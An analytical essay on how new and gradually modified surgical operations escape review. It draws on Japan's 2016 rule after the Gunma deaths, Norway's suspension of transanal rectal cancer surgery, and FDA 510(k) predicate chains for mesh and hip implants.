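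In April 2015 the subcommittee advised the minister to revoke Gunma's status as an advanced hospital, a category for large hospitals that provide, develop and teach advanced medicine. The hospital then lost that status.

### The 2016 definition

The health ministry then inspected all 84 advanced hospitals between June and September 2015. Its report, reprinted in *Reference Materials* (2016), found that some hospitals had no committee or manual for introducing new techniques, and that in others only some departments followed the rules.

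On 10 June 2016 the ministry issued standards for what it calls *kōnando shinki iryō gijutsu*, usually translated as "highly difficult new medical technology". The term covers operations as well as equipment. The ministry's notice explaining the standards (2016) defines it as a medical technique that meets two conditions:

- The hospital has never carried it out, leaving aside minor changes of surgical technique and the like.
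- Carrying it out could foreseeably cause a patient's death or other serious effects.

The ministry does not explain in the notice what makes a change minor, and gives no examples. The baseline for comparison is everything the hospital has done before, regardless of how long ago or with what results.

The head of the department first decides whether an operation meets the definition, and consults a designated unit of the hospital if this is unclear. If the operation meets the definition, the head must apply to that unit before anyone performs it. The application covers the operation's advantages over existing ones, including how severe and how likely its complications are. It also covers the facilities and support available, the team's experience and how patients will give consent.

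The unit consults a committee of at least three doctors or dentists, which must include one from a related department, one from a different department and one from patient safety. Members from the applicant's own department do not take part. If the evidence for the operation is not yet established, the committee considers whether surgeons should do it only as research. The unit then makes the decision.

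After approval, the department head must report regularly on every patient who has the operation, and again if one dies. The unit must also check the medical records, both at intervals and after a death, to see whether surgeons followed the procedure. For an operation the hospital has done before, the department head must check again that the arrangements for carrying it out are adequate if they have changed greatly, but does not have to apply to the unit.

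Hospitals that already had advanced status had until 31 March 2017 to comply if they gave the minister a plan. The ministry later extended the same definition to core clinical research hospitals, a separate category. Hospitals seem to have copied the definition rather than interpreted it. Tokyo Medical and Dental University's rule (2017) repeats the ministry's wording, changing only "the hospital concerned" to "this hospital". Asahikawa Medical University's rule (2018, amended 2024) gives more help with the application and has departments check a new technique against any standards set by the relevant professional society. In April 2026 the ministry revised its rules for advanced hospitals (2026), and the changes on patient safety are due to take effect on 1 April 2027.

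### Adding danger to novelty

Despite the name, neither condition measures difficulty, so the definition includes an easy operation that could kill a patient and excludes a very hard one with mild consequences.

The second condition reduces the number of reviews. Under a first-use trigger like the ones many English hospitals use, a committee might spend an afternoon reviewing a new way of closing skin. The Japanese definition lets the hospital skip that review and spend the time on operations that could kill a patient.

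Under NICE's test, a surgeon who believes her version is as safe as the original has a reason not to report it. The Japanese test removes that reason because it concerns how dangerous the operation is, whether or not it is more dangerous than the old one. A liver surgeon might sincerely believe that keyhole surgery is gentler than open surgery, but his belief would not exempt him, because removing half a liver could still kill the patient.

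But the ministry doesn't specify how likely death has to be. Almost any operation under general anaesthetic could kill a patient, so on a literal reading nearly every operation would meet this condition, and the first condition would have to decide which ones to review. Hospitals have to set their own threshold, and two department heads could choose very different ones. The condition also depends on hospitals foreseeing the danger. A hernia mesh that leaves some patients in pain for years might never look dangerous enough to review, although it would have been reviewed if novelty were the only test.

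The second condition hardly distinguishes between liver resections, because both small and large ones can kill a patient. Whether a larger resection needs a fresh application therefore depends on whether someone regards it as a new technique or as a minor change to an old one.

### How hospitals review surgery

Little evidence has been published on how department heads make that choice. Sato, Yukawa and Doi (2020), in *Supervision of new surgical procedures in Japan*, examined supervision at university hospitals. They start from the observation that surgeons sometimes develop new procedures during ordinary patient care, the situation that a rule requiring prior application handles worst.

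*Current Status and Issues of Ethical Review for Surgical Research*, a later paper by the same researchers (Doi, Yukawa and Sato, 2022), reports that 30 of 39 university hospitals (77%) reviewed the technical side of a proposed operation, and only 22 (56%) evaluated a study's progress and results. Twenty-six of the 39 named technical and ethical review as the most difficult part. These figures concern research, so they are only indirect evidence about the committees set up under the 2016 rule. Still, if hospitals find it hard to judge the technical side of a formal research protocol, they will probably find it no easier to decide whether removing one more liver segment is a minor change.

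### Whether the definition would have caught Gunma

If the rule had existed in December 2010, it would have covered Gunma's first keyhole liver resection, because the procedure was new to the hospital and a patient could die from it. Even a small resection would have needed an application, whether or not insurance covered it. The committee reviewing the application would have considered the surgeon's experience and the support available to him. The reform committee later found that his team had only two or three doctors, too few for its number of patients.

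The rule should also have covered the first keyhole removal of half a liver. It is hard to call that a minor change from cutting out a small tumour, especially since the specialty's own society puts the two operations in different classes.

The definition handles gradual changes poorly. A surgeon could go from a small partial resection to a larger one, then to removing a whole segment, then two. Each operation would resemble the one before, and the hospital would gain experience each time, so the next would look less new. The surgeon could also argue that the hospital already did keyhole liver surgery and already removed half the liver through an open incision, and that he was only combining the two. The definition does not mention combinations. An application beforehand would not have helped the patient in Case II-36 either, because the surgeon chose the larger operation after starting the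 smaller one.

The department head at Gunma would also have been the wrong person to make the decision. Giving it to the department head instead of the surgeon is generally an improvement, and might have helped with a surgeon like Paterson. But Gunma's department head was registered as an operating surgeon for operations he did not always attend. According to the reform committee, he also published clearly inappropriate data about the department's treatments in a medical journal. It seems unlikely that he would have classified the operations more carefully than the surgeon did.

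So the definition would probably have covered the start of keyhole liver surgery at Gunma but might well have missed much of the extension. The duty to report deaths looks like the better protection, but it would have applied only if somebody had sought approval. The ministry's inspectors also proposed that hospitals report every death to their patient safety department, whatever the operation. That rule would have applied even if nobody had thought the surgery was new. With eight deaths over about three and a half years, someone outside the surgeon's department would have had several chances to stop him.

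Gunma's surgeons resumed the larger keyhole resections in 2020. Beforehand, they visited other hospitals, practised on animals and donated bodies, completed more than 150 of the smaller resections and obtained ethics committee approval, according to a Gunma University notice about a study of the results. The 2016 definition probably did not require them to apply for approval, because the hospital had already removed the right half of a liver by keyhole surgery (case II-36), so the operation was no longer new there by the ministry's wording.

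## Transanal surgery for rectal cancer and Norway's halt

Nobody submitted Paterson's mastectomy or Gunma's larger liver resections for review as new operations. Surgeons and national bodies did recognise that transanal surgery for rectal cancer, in which the surgeon operates partly through the anus, was new. It still spread to several countries before anyone knew how often the cancer would come back. Norwegian surgeons stopped using it in late 2018, after 157 patients.

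### From above and from below

The standard operation for rectal cancer is total mesorectal excision. The surgeon works down from the abdomen and removes the rectum together with the mesorectum, the fatty tissue around it, which contains lymph nodes the cancer may have reached. Cancer cells left in the pelvis can grow into a new tumour there, which is called a local recurrence.

Ukom's *Maintaining patient safety with new surgical and invasive methods*, a report by the state commission that investigates failures in Norwegian healthcare, describes how Norway introduced this operation with some care through a national project that began in 1993. Surgeons took courses in the technique, pathologists learned to describe the removed tissue in a standard way, and from 1996 a registry tracked the patients. Between 1993 and 1999, local recurrence fell from 28% to 8%.

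Keyhole surgery later made the operation harder in some patients, especially overweight men, because the instruments have little room at the bottom of a narrow pelvis. In 2010 the surgeons Sylla and Lacy presented a way around this. As NICE's *Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer* (2021) describes it, the surgeon first frees the left colon and upper rectum by keyhole surgery from above. The surgeon then inserts an operating platform into the anus and closes the rectum with a purse-string suture, a stitch that pulls the opening shut like a drawstring. After cutting through the full thickness of the rectal wall, the surgeon works upwards around the mesorectum until the two dissections meet. The tissue comes out through the anus or, if the tumour is large, through a small cut in the abdomen.

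The transanal operation can easily be seen as just another route to the same result, since the goal is the same, the pathologist receives the same piece of tissue, and the name is the old one with a word added. Early research suited this view. Larsen, Pfeffer and Kørner (2019) point out in *Norwegian moratorium on transanal total mesorectal excision* that most studies had looked at the quality of the removed tissue and at whether cancer reached its edges. The transanal operation does well on both. In one review of 2,048 patients, summarised in NICE's *Interventional procedure overview of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer* (2021), surgeons achieved clear edges in 96% of transanal operations and 93% of keyhole ones.

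But with the new route, cancer cells may leak into the pelvis while the surgeon works from below if the purse-string suture is loose. The flow of gas during the dissection might also play a part. Larsen and colleagues note that nobody can assess this by examining the removed tissue.

### NICE's guidance

NICE first published guidance on the operation in March 2015. According to Ukom, NICE described the evidence on safety and efficacy as limited in quantity and quality. Surgeons who wanted to try the operation had to inform senior management, explain the uncertainty to patients in detail and in writing, and follow the results through monitoring or research.

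On 15 December 2021, NICE replaced this with a stricter recommendation that surgeons use the operation only in research. It now considered the evidence on efficacy adequate but the evidence on safety inconsistent, with signs of possible major harms, including damage to nearby structures and the spread of cancer cells. NICE renumbered the guidance in January 2026 but did not change the recommendation.

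NICE does not explain in its 2021 guidance why it treated the operation as a procedure to assess. Its general test, whether a variation may have a different safety or efficacy profile, would certainly allow this. For the later review, it asked experts whether the operation was a minor variation or novel. Nader Francis, in his *Professional Expert Questionnaire* (2020), chose "Definitely novel and of uncertain safety and efficacy", as did another colorectal surgeon, Nicola Fearnhead. Francis, who had led the UK's pilot training programme, said the novel part was the surgery done through the anus. He contrasted it with robotic surgery, which he thought only made keyhole surgery easier.

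Both surgeons replied after the Norwegian results had come out, and the results may have influenced them. But the Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain and Ireland had already called the operation "a relatively new technique" in a May 2016 position statement. The association also noted a surge of interest among surgeons and a lack of randomised evidence (ACPGBI, 2016).

In the UK the label had some effect. The association set up a training programme with entry criteria for hospitals and surgeons, and required them to record every case in a registry. In 2021 it told NICE that the early results were acceptable, with cancer reaching the edge of the removed tissue in 4% of patients and significant complications in 13%. But it was still waiting for long-term results more than six years after NICE's first guidance.

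### Seven Norwegian hospitals

A local hospital did Norway's first transanal operation in October 2014, without any protocol. Three more hospitals started in 2015. The national guidelines on bowel cancer first mentioned the operation in February 2017, according to Ukom's *Timeline for use of taTME* (2022). They described it as still in development and advised surgeons to use it only in prospective clinical trials, with patients properly informed. Three more hospitals then began using it anyway.

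Only one of the seven hospitals wrote a trial protocol with written consent, and it did not apply to a research ethics committee. Two others regarded the operation as a quality project. In every hospital the surgical department made the decision without involving senior medical management. Most patients heard only in conversation that the method was still developing. The hospitals that began without a trial told Ukom they had considered the operation well enough documented.

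The surgeons had some reason for confidence. Four of the hospitals did nearly all the operations, and Larsen and colleagues report that the surgeons there were experienced in keyhole and transanal surgery and had trained at workshops in England and Spain. CAGS's *The Suspension of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision (TaTME) in Norway* (2020), a webinar by Canadian surgeons, describes training programmes around the world that promoted the operation, often with industry sponsorship. A surgeon could easily leave one believing that the main remaining problem was learning to do the operation well.

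Norway also had a national scheme for assessing new treatments, but nobody submitted the operation to it until June 2019. Nearly four-fifths of the proposals it received between 2013 and 2020 were for drugs. Ukom considers the scheme unsuitable for operations that surgeons are still trying out, because it refuses treatments outright when the evidence is limited. Surgeons therefore have a good reason not to submit such operations.

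In February 2019, after Norwegian surgeons had agreed to stop the operation, one hospital approached a research ethics committee about sending its patients' data to a registry in England. The committee replied that the project was quality assurance of an established treatment and did not need its approval.

### How surgeons found the recurrences

In March 2018, surgeons at the Radium Hospital in Oslo noticed three patients with complicated local recurrences, in which tumours had grown in several places at once. They checked the patients' histories and found that all three had had the transanal operation. The hospital treats every recurrence of rectal cancer in Norway's south-eastern health region, where most of the transanal operations took place, so patients from several hospitals all came there.

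The surgeons presented their concerns at a national meeting in April. By September they knew of five recurrences. At a meeting in October 2018, Norway's gastrointestinal surgeons agreed to suspend the operation and audit every case. In December their national cancer group decided to recommend that the health authorities halt it. By January 2019 the number of known recurrences had reached nine. That month the group wrote to the regional medical directors, advising against the operation until there was a national training programme and a study that included every patient.

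Norway's colorectal cancer registry had not detected the problem, although a letter sent to patients on the health minister's behalf in 2020 gave the impression that it had. The registry form had no box for the transanal operation, so patients who had it were mixed in with everyone else. Some surgeons had asked for a box, and the Cancer Registry knew about the gap. Norway diagnoses about 1,100 rectal cancers a year, so 157 operations over four years would hardly have moved the national average. The auditors had to collect the data from each hospital, and Ukom calls the discovery "almost a coincidence".

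### The audit

*Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer has been suspended in Norway* (Wasmuth, Færden and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for all 157 patients, who had surgery between October 2014 and October 2018. It compares these patients with those in two national registries, one for colorectal cancer and one for gastrointestinal surgery. The median follow-up was 19.5 months.

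| Outcome | Transanal operation | National comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Local recurrence, estimated at 2.4 years | 11.6% (95% confidence interval 6.6–19.9) | 2.4% (1.4–4.3) |
| Leak from the join in the bowel that led to another operation | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Death within 30 days | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Twelve patients (7.6%) had a local recurrence. The estimate of 11.6% is higher because it allows for patients whose follow-up was still short. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the recurrence rate was 6.7 times the national rate (confidence interval 2.9 to 15.3). The interval is wide, as expected with only 12 recurrences, but even its lower end is nearly a threefold increase. The evidence on leaks is weaker because the difference was barely statistically significant.

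The audit was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Germer and Reibetanz (2020) note in *Die Durchführung der transanalen total mesorektalen Exzision wurde in Norwegen aufgrund ungünstiger Ergebnisse ausgesetzt*, a German commentary on the audit, that the transanal patients had less advanced tumours than the registry patients. This difference should have favoured the transanal operation.

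The details of the recurrences are also evidence against judging the operation by the tissue removed. According to NICE, eight of the 12 patients with a recurrence had no cancer at the edges of that tissue. Eight of the recurrences were extensive or in several places, which was unusual after the standard operation.

### Learning, volume and results elsewhere

Defenders of the operation replied that surgeons were still learning it. Wasmuth and colleagues had rejected this explanation and suggested that "it may be the method (not the training) that is the problem". Some Norwegian surgeons pointed out that recurrences had also followed operations by colleagues already experienced in the technique.

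Dutch data support the learning explanation better than the Norwegian data. *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation* examined the first ten operations at each of 12 Dutch hospitals, where surgeons had followed a structured training programme with supervision. The cancer came back locally in 12 of 120 patients, and in eight of those 12 it grew in several places, much as in Norway. A larger audit, *The learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer*, followed 624 patients at six hospitals. Local recurrence at three years was 14% for each hospital's first ten operations, 5% for the next 30 and 6% after that. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates were 10%, 3% and 3%.

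If each of Norway's four main hospitals did at least ten operations, about 45 of the country's 157 were among a hospital's first ten. Applying the unadjusted Dutch rates gives a rough estimate that 8% of the Norwegian patients would have had a local recurrence within three years. That is below the audit's estimate of 11.6% but within its margin of error, so inexperience could explain much of the excess.

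The learning curve is a poor defence of how the hospitals introduced the operation, though. The first ten patients at a hospital need to know about that risk more than anyone, but most of the Norwegian patients had no written information. Larsen and colleagues quote a New York State memorandum on keyhole surgery, which stated that a learning curve "is not a valid justification for patient injury".

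A related reply is that the Norwegian hospitals did too few operations. Norwegian surgeons did only about 110 transanal operations from 2015 to 2017, or roughly nine a year at each of the four main hospitals. That is not much practice for a team of surgeons, though Germer and Reibetanz assume that these hospitals had the necessary expertise because they treated 152 of the 157 patients. The UK association later recommended that a hospital do the operation only if it carried out more than 40 rectal cancer resections a year and more than 25 transanal resections for any disease. The Norwegian hospitals may have done other transanal resections in addition to the nine a year.

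Results elsewhere were better. *Association of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision With Local Recurrence of Rectal Cancer* reports a 96% probability of remaining free of local recurrence at three years among 608 patients at eight high-volume Canadian hospitals. An international study of 767 patients found a three-year recurrence rate of 4%. These figures show what good centres can achieve, but are weaker evidence of how an ordinary hospital would do if it started on its own.

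Treatment before surgery may also have differed. In the international registry, 58% of patients had chemotherapy, radiotherapy or both before the operation, compared with about 30% of rectal cancer patients in Norway. Such treatment might kill cancer cells that leak through a loose suture. Larsen and colleagues doubted that the difference in treatment explained the recurrences, because many countries have guidelines similar to Norway's.

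*The ACPGBI recommends pause for reflection on transanal total mesorectal excision*, which the UK association published in 2020, lists features, such as a very low tumour, that make cancer more likely to reach the edge of the removed tissue in a transanal operation. Surgeons often give the same features as reasons for choosing the operation, so it may be hardest to do safely in the patients they designed it for.

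### The randomised trials

The largest trials so far suggest that skilled surgeons can do the operation without causing more recurrences than keyhole surgery does. A Chinese trial randomly assigned 1,115 patients at 16 centres to the transanal or the keyhole operation. Local recurrence at three years was 3.6% after the transanal operation and 4.4% after the keyhole one.

COLOR III, an international trial at 28 hospitals, published short-term results for 1,103 patients in 2026. BJS Academy's *Transanal total mesorectal excision versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* (2026) reports no significant difference between transanal and keyhole surgery in complications, leaks or the edges of the removed tissue. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 1% of transanal operations and 17% of keyhole ones. But the trial's main outcome is local recurrence at three years, and ReachMD reported in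 July 2026 that follow-up was still under way. The similar tissue edges are only mildly reassuring, because most of the recurrences in Norway followed operations with clear edges.

These results do not show that the Norwegian audit was wrong. COLOR III's organisers assessed surgeons' competence from videos before admitting them to the trial, according to OncoDaily's *Insights from the COLOR III Phase 3 Trial*. A trial like this tests the operation as done by surgeons who have already learned it. The audit measured what happened when seven hospitals each introduced the operation in its own way. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the operation needs both kinds of evidence.

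### Why a small hospital could not have seen it

The four main hospitals treated an average of 38 patients each. Among 38 patients, there would be about one local recurrence at the national rate and about three at the rate in the audit. Even if the transanal operation were as safe as the standard one, three or more recurrences would occur by chance about one time in 16. A single hospital would need many more patients to detect a difference reliably. The three hospitals that gave up early had only five patients in total.

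About 20 Norwegian hospitals operate on new rectal cancers, but each of the four health regions sends recurrences to a single hospital, so surgeons might not have seen their own patients' recurrences. The tumours looked unusual, which was enough to make the Radium Hospital suspicious without a statistical test. If the recurrences had been as frequent but looked ordinary, the problem would probably have taken longer to notice.

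Outcome records were still essential. Three strange cases could justify an alarm, but only the registry could provide the 2.4% to compare the new operation against. Norway had that figure because it had tracked patients since introducing the standard operation in the 1990s. Many modified operations lack such a baseline because nobody has measured the original's results so carefully.

Ukom recommends "a very low threshold" for treating a change in technique, equipment or organisation as a new method, which surgeons should test in a clinical trial. But Norway's threshold does not seem to have been the main problem. The national guidelines already stated that the operation was unproven and should be done in trials, and hospitals performed it outside trials anyway. A lower threshold would class more changes as new methods, but departments were free to ignore that classification. Ukom also proposes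 that a hospital's senior management make the decision, which is more promising because a medical director could have refused to let surgeons start without a trial.

Ukom also warns that registries are not enough by themselves. A registry can track a new operation only if its form records that operation separately from the old one. The UK association asked for this distinction in 2020, when it recommended adding the transanal operation to the national bowel cancer audit for England and Wales. It also wanted the voluntary international registry checked against NHS data to find out how many operations surgeons had left out.

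## How small changes add up without a review

Norwegian surgeons could stop doing the transanal operation because it had a name and they knew when it was introduced. A changed operation often has no name of its own and no clear starting date. The bowel surgeon in the section on hospital policies changed her operation one detail at a time, until her hospital would have wanted to review the result if she had proposed it all at once. This is incremental drift, a series of changes that are each too small to require review but together make a large change.

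### How often operations change

*Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* gives the most detailed count of modifications, drawn from 104 studies of new operations and devices that followed the IDEAL framework. It found 425 modifications in 76 of the studies, with between one and 19 in each. Of these, 283 were changes to the procedure, 94 to a device and 48 to the choice of patients. Most changes to procedures were technical, such as adding, removing or repeating steps, using different materials or tools, or putting the patient in a different position.

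The total includes 56 cases in which the surgeon switched to another operation or gave up, and many of these were probably responses to trouble rather than planned changes. Excluding them leaves 369 changes, or nearly five for each of the 76 studies. About 70% of the 104 studies had 50 patients or fewer. If a surgeon makes five changes over 40 patients, each of the six versions of the operation is used on an average of six or seven patients, which is far too few to show how safe any version is.

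The count is hard to apply to everyday surgery. It may be too high, because new operations presumably change more than settled ones. But researchers who follow IDEAL are more likely than most to report their changes, and even so, 28 of their studies reported none. Readers can't tell whether those studies made no changes or didn't report them. Some descriptions of changes were too vague to use, such as "The intervention needed to be refined". Only two studies described the size of a change, as "major" or "minor", and none defined its term for a modification.

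*Development of a conceptual framework for reporting modifications in surgical innovation* (Hossaini, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) found no definition of "modification" in 49 reviews and opinion pieces. It did find eight ways of classifying modifications, and some agreement that a "major" change to an operation brings more risk or uncertainty, needs more training or requires outside scrutiny.

In the same articles, they found two ways for an old operation to become a new one. A surgeon can change one aspect of it, or several changes to different aspects can accumulate. Writers on medical devices call the second process "predicate creep" or "design drift".

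From this material, Hossaini and colleagues built a three-part framework for reporting modifications. For a surgeon who stops leaving a drain after bowel surgery, the baseline data would cover how developed the operation is, what she is trying to achieve, which patients she accepts and what she learned from earlier cases. The details would cover what she changed, why, and how large she thinks the change is. The consequences would cover what happened to the patients and whether she will keep the change, abandon it or modify it further.

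This would be a big improvement on "refined". But the baseline data describe the background to a change without tying it to one fixed earlier version. A surgeon could fill in ten good reports, each comparing her operation with last month's, and still not show how much it had changed in total. The framework also needs testing, as Hossaini and colleagues acknowledge.

### An illustration with ten changes

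In this invented example, 2% of patients have a serious complication after an operation, and the hospital reviews any change that raises this rate by a fifth or more. A surgeon makes ten changes, and each one raises the rate by a twentieth.

| Changes made | Complication rate | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.10% | 5% | 5% |
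| 3 | 2.32% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 2.43% | 5% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.81% | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 3.26% | 5% | 63% |

If the hospital compares each version with the one before, no change comes near the threshold, so it reviews none of them. By the end the rate is about 3.3%, so 13 more patients in every thousand have the complication than at the start. If the hospital had compared each version with the one it originally reviewed, the fourth change would have crossed the threshold.

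The surgeon could not have detected the effect of each step from her results either. A study with 80% power at the 5% level would detect a real difference four times in five and, if there were none, give a false positive one time in 20. It would need about 315,000 patients in each group to tell a rate of 2.1% from 2.0%. A surgeon who did 200 of these operations a year would take over 1,500 years to fill one group. Detecting the whole rise from 2.0% to 3.3% would require about 2,500 patients in each group, or more than 12 years of her work for one of them.

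In an ordinary year she would see about four complications before the changes and six or seven after them. Even if she had changed nothing, she would see seven or more by chance in about one year in nine.

The example is unfair to surgeons in assuming that every change does harm. If five of the ten changes raised the complication rate by a twentieth and the other five lowered it by a twentieth, the rate would end at just under 2%. Surgeons have improved many operations through this kind of gradual change. But a surgeon notices at once if leaving out a step saves ten minutes, and she has no way of noticing if it causes a twentieth more complications. She will therefore tend to keep convenient changes whether or not they are slightly harmful.

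### Mesh and hip implants

The best-documented examples of this process concern medical devices. Manufacturers can bring many devices onto the US market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is substantially equivalent to a predicate device, meaning one already on the market. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The predicate may have entered by the same route, based on an older predicate, and so on back to devices that were already on sale when Congress changed the law in 1976.

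*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traces one such family. Surgeons use vaginal mesh to treat urinary incontinence and prolapse, in which organs slip out of place. One root of the family is Mersilene Mesh, which surgeons had used for hernias since 1954 and the FDA cleared in 1985. In 1996 the FDA cleared the ProteGen Sling with Mersilene as its predicate, although *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. The FDA soon cleared other devices linked to ProteGen, including the IN-SLING in 1997 and a tension-free vaginal tape in 1998.

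Heneghan and colleagues found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately relied on Mersilene and ProteGen. They found no clinical trial evidence for any of these devices at the time of clearance. Researchers later published randomised trials of some of the meshes, a median of five years after clearance and in one case 14 years after. ProteGen's manufacturer withdrew it from the market as complications increased, according to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*, but later meshes still depended on its clearance.

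Heneghan and colleagues cite evidence that one type of product in the chain, the sling placed under the middle of the urethra, is safe and effective. The serious concerns were about mesh for prolapse, where women had infections, perforated organs and mesh that wore through the vaginal wall. The material had moved from hernia repair to treating incontinence and then prolapse, and at each move the manufacturer could cite the previous product.

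*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) measured how long such chains become by tracing the ancestry of the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate, which had reached the market only about four and a half years earlier. But the median mesh had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. If, for illustration, each generation had been 5% worse than its parent, the newest mesh would be about 41% worse than its oldest ancestor, though nobody has measured the meshes in this way.

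Manufacturers list only the immediate predicates, so a reader of one application would not see the rest of the family. Of the 74 new meshes with enough information to trace, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in their design or materials. Zargar and Carr could not easily quantify how far a descendant inherits such a flaw. However, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports an association between citing a recalled predicate and a later recall of the new device, which is some indirect evidence that descendants can inherit flaws.

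The other well-known chain ends with the DePuy ASR XL, a hip implant whose ball and socket were both metal. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh et al., 2013) traces it back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the socket component. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. That September, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing it unusually often. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". The company withdrew it worldwide in 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

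The hip implant also shows how a new combination of parts can pass a test of similarity. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* reports that a manufacturer could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices. A new implant might therefore resemble one earlier device in its socket and another in its ball, although no earlier patient had received the two together.

### What carries over to technique

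The FDA reviewed every device added to these chains after 1976, whereas small changes to an operation can build up without any review. The weakness was that reviewers compared each device with a recent, related device, so a favourable decision meant only that the new device was no less safe and effective than that one.

Hospitals make similar comparisons, usually with less documentation. When three English hospitals approved robotic operations by citing NICE's guidance on keyhole surgery, they treated the robot much as the FDA treats a new mesh. Policies that compare a change with "existing practice" also use a reference that shifts over time. Indications can change in surgery too, as they do for devices. A surgeon who extends an operation from one group of patients to a slightly different one, and then to another, relies on evidence from people who resemble her patients less and less.

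A single small change in surgical technique probably harms fewer people than a small change to a device. A factory reproduces a design flaw in every copy, and an implant may stay in the body for life, whereas a surgeon who regrets a change can go back to her old technique the next day. But a change in technique is much harder to trace. Zargar and Carr could reconstruct the history of meshes because each clearance had a number, a date and usually a named predicate, although the predicates were missing in 128 cases. The nearest equivalent for an operation is the operation notes, which may all have the same title.

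### Four causes of escape

Drift can escape review for four separate reasons, and a hospital that deals with one of them may still have the others.

The hospital has a sensible threshold, and somebody applies it honestly to every change. The changes in the table still add up without a review because each one is compared with the latest version, so the baseline keeps changing.

Choosing the right earlier version for comparison does not help much if the surgeon estimates the effect of her own changes. She usually expects no harm, so she puts the extra risk of each change at zero, and her estimate of the total is still zero after ten changes. This can happen even if she is honest and careful, because the true effect of each change is too small for her to see. Giving the decision to her department head, as Japan did after the deaths at Gunma, helps only if the head has better information than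 she does.

A trigger for review can also measure the wrong thing. A rule about first use applies only once. A rule about technique doesn't cover a surgeon who does the same operation on steadily older and sicker patients, even though changes in patient selection made up 48 of the 425 modifications in the IDEAL studies. A rule about results can track the wrong result. In Norway, the edges of the removed tissue looked fine while the cancer was coming back elsewhere in the pelvis.

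Finally, there may be nobody tracking the changes. Three surgeons at one hospital might each make three different changes to an operation and still consider her own version close to the standard one. The hospital would then have three different operations under one name. If a committee asked what had changed since it approved the operation, the surgeons would have to answer from memory, and none of them would know about all nine changes.

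### Comparing with the last reviewed version

In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (1997), the FDA told manufacturers changing their own devices to compare the changed device with their most recently cleared one, and to apply for a new clearance when a change, or "the sum of the incremental changes", could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This keeps the starting point from moving with each unreviewed change.

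The replacement guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), keeps the rule. A manufacturer may make several changes without applying, but each time it should compare the result with the last cleared version, which the FDA calls the "original device". It should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. If the cumulative effect stays below the threshold, the manufacturer must document the changes. When it eventually applies, it should also describe earlier changes that did not require an application, if they concern anything the first application would have covered. For example, the new application should mention a changed warning on the label, but usually need not mention a different resistor on a circuit board.

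A companion document, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), applies the same threshold and reference version to software. The FDA treats small software changes as design changes, even if manufacturers call them something else, such as a "patch" or "tweak".

Surgeons could borrow two other features of this guidance. First, the FDA's rule covers improvements, so a manufacturer that changes a device to make it significantly safer will probably need a new clearance. Under such a rule, a surgeon could not avoid review by saying she expected better results. Second, in its software guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers judge a risk by severity alone if they can't estimate how likely the harm is. A surgeon can't tell whether her new stitch makes leaks 5% more common, but she knows how bad a leak is. Judging by severity has the same drawback as Japan's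 definition, because most operations can lead to severe harm.

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, although the regulation behind it is. The manufacturer still judges for itself whether its changes have reached the threshold, but it must keep records and show them to an FDA investigator on request.

A less obvious gap is that the reference version changes every time the FDA clears a new one. In the illustration, a hospital with this rule would review the operation after the fourth change, at a rate of 2.43%. If the committee accepted that rise, it would next review the operation after the eighth change, comparing the new rate of 2.95% with 2.43%. If it accepted that rise too, the rate would reach 3.3% by the tenth change. The rule is still a real improvement, because it replaces many small unreviewed steps with a few larger reviewed ones. But to stop the drift, the committee would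 also have to compare each new version with the first one it approved, or set a rate that no version may exceed.

The rule also doesn't prevent chains of predicates like those for meshes and hip implants. In the guidance, the FDA distinguishes comparing a device with its own last cleared version from comparing it with a predicate. A manufacturer can't change a device much from its last cleared version without applying again, but it can use a recent product as the predicate in that application.

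Stricter rules also create more work, and manufacturers have resisted them. When the FDA tried to update the 1997 guidance in 2011, companies argued that the number of applications would grow exponentially, and Congress had the new document withdrawn the following year, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). The companies had an interest in predicting a large increase, so its size is uncertain, but it is easier to believe that there would have been some increase.

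Before reviewing anything, a hospital would also need a description of the approved operation that was detailed enough for somebody to compare with a later version years afterward. Many committees probably have only an application form. After a decade of improvements, surgeons might be comparing their work with an operation that nobody would still want to do. The committee would then have to review the current version anyway to have a useful reference.

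### Change plans agreed in advance

Another approach is to review the series of changes before it starts. The FDA allows this through a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application to market a device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, describes three parts of the plan: the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

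*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application. In August 2024 the FDA published a draft that would extend such plans beyond AI to other devices, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

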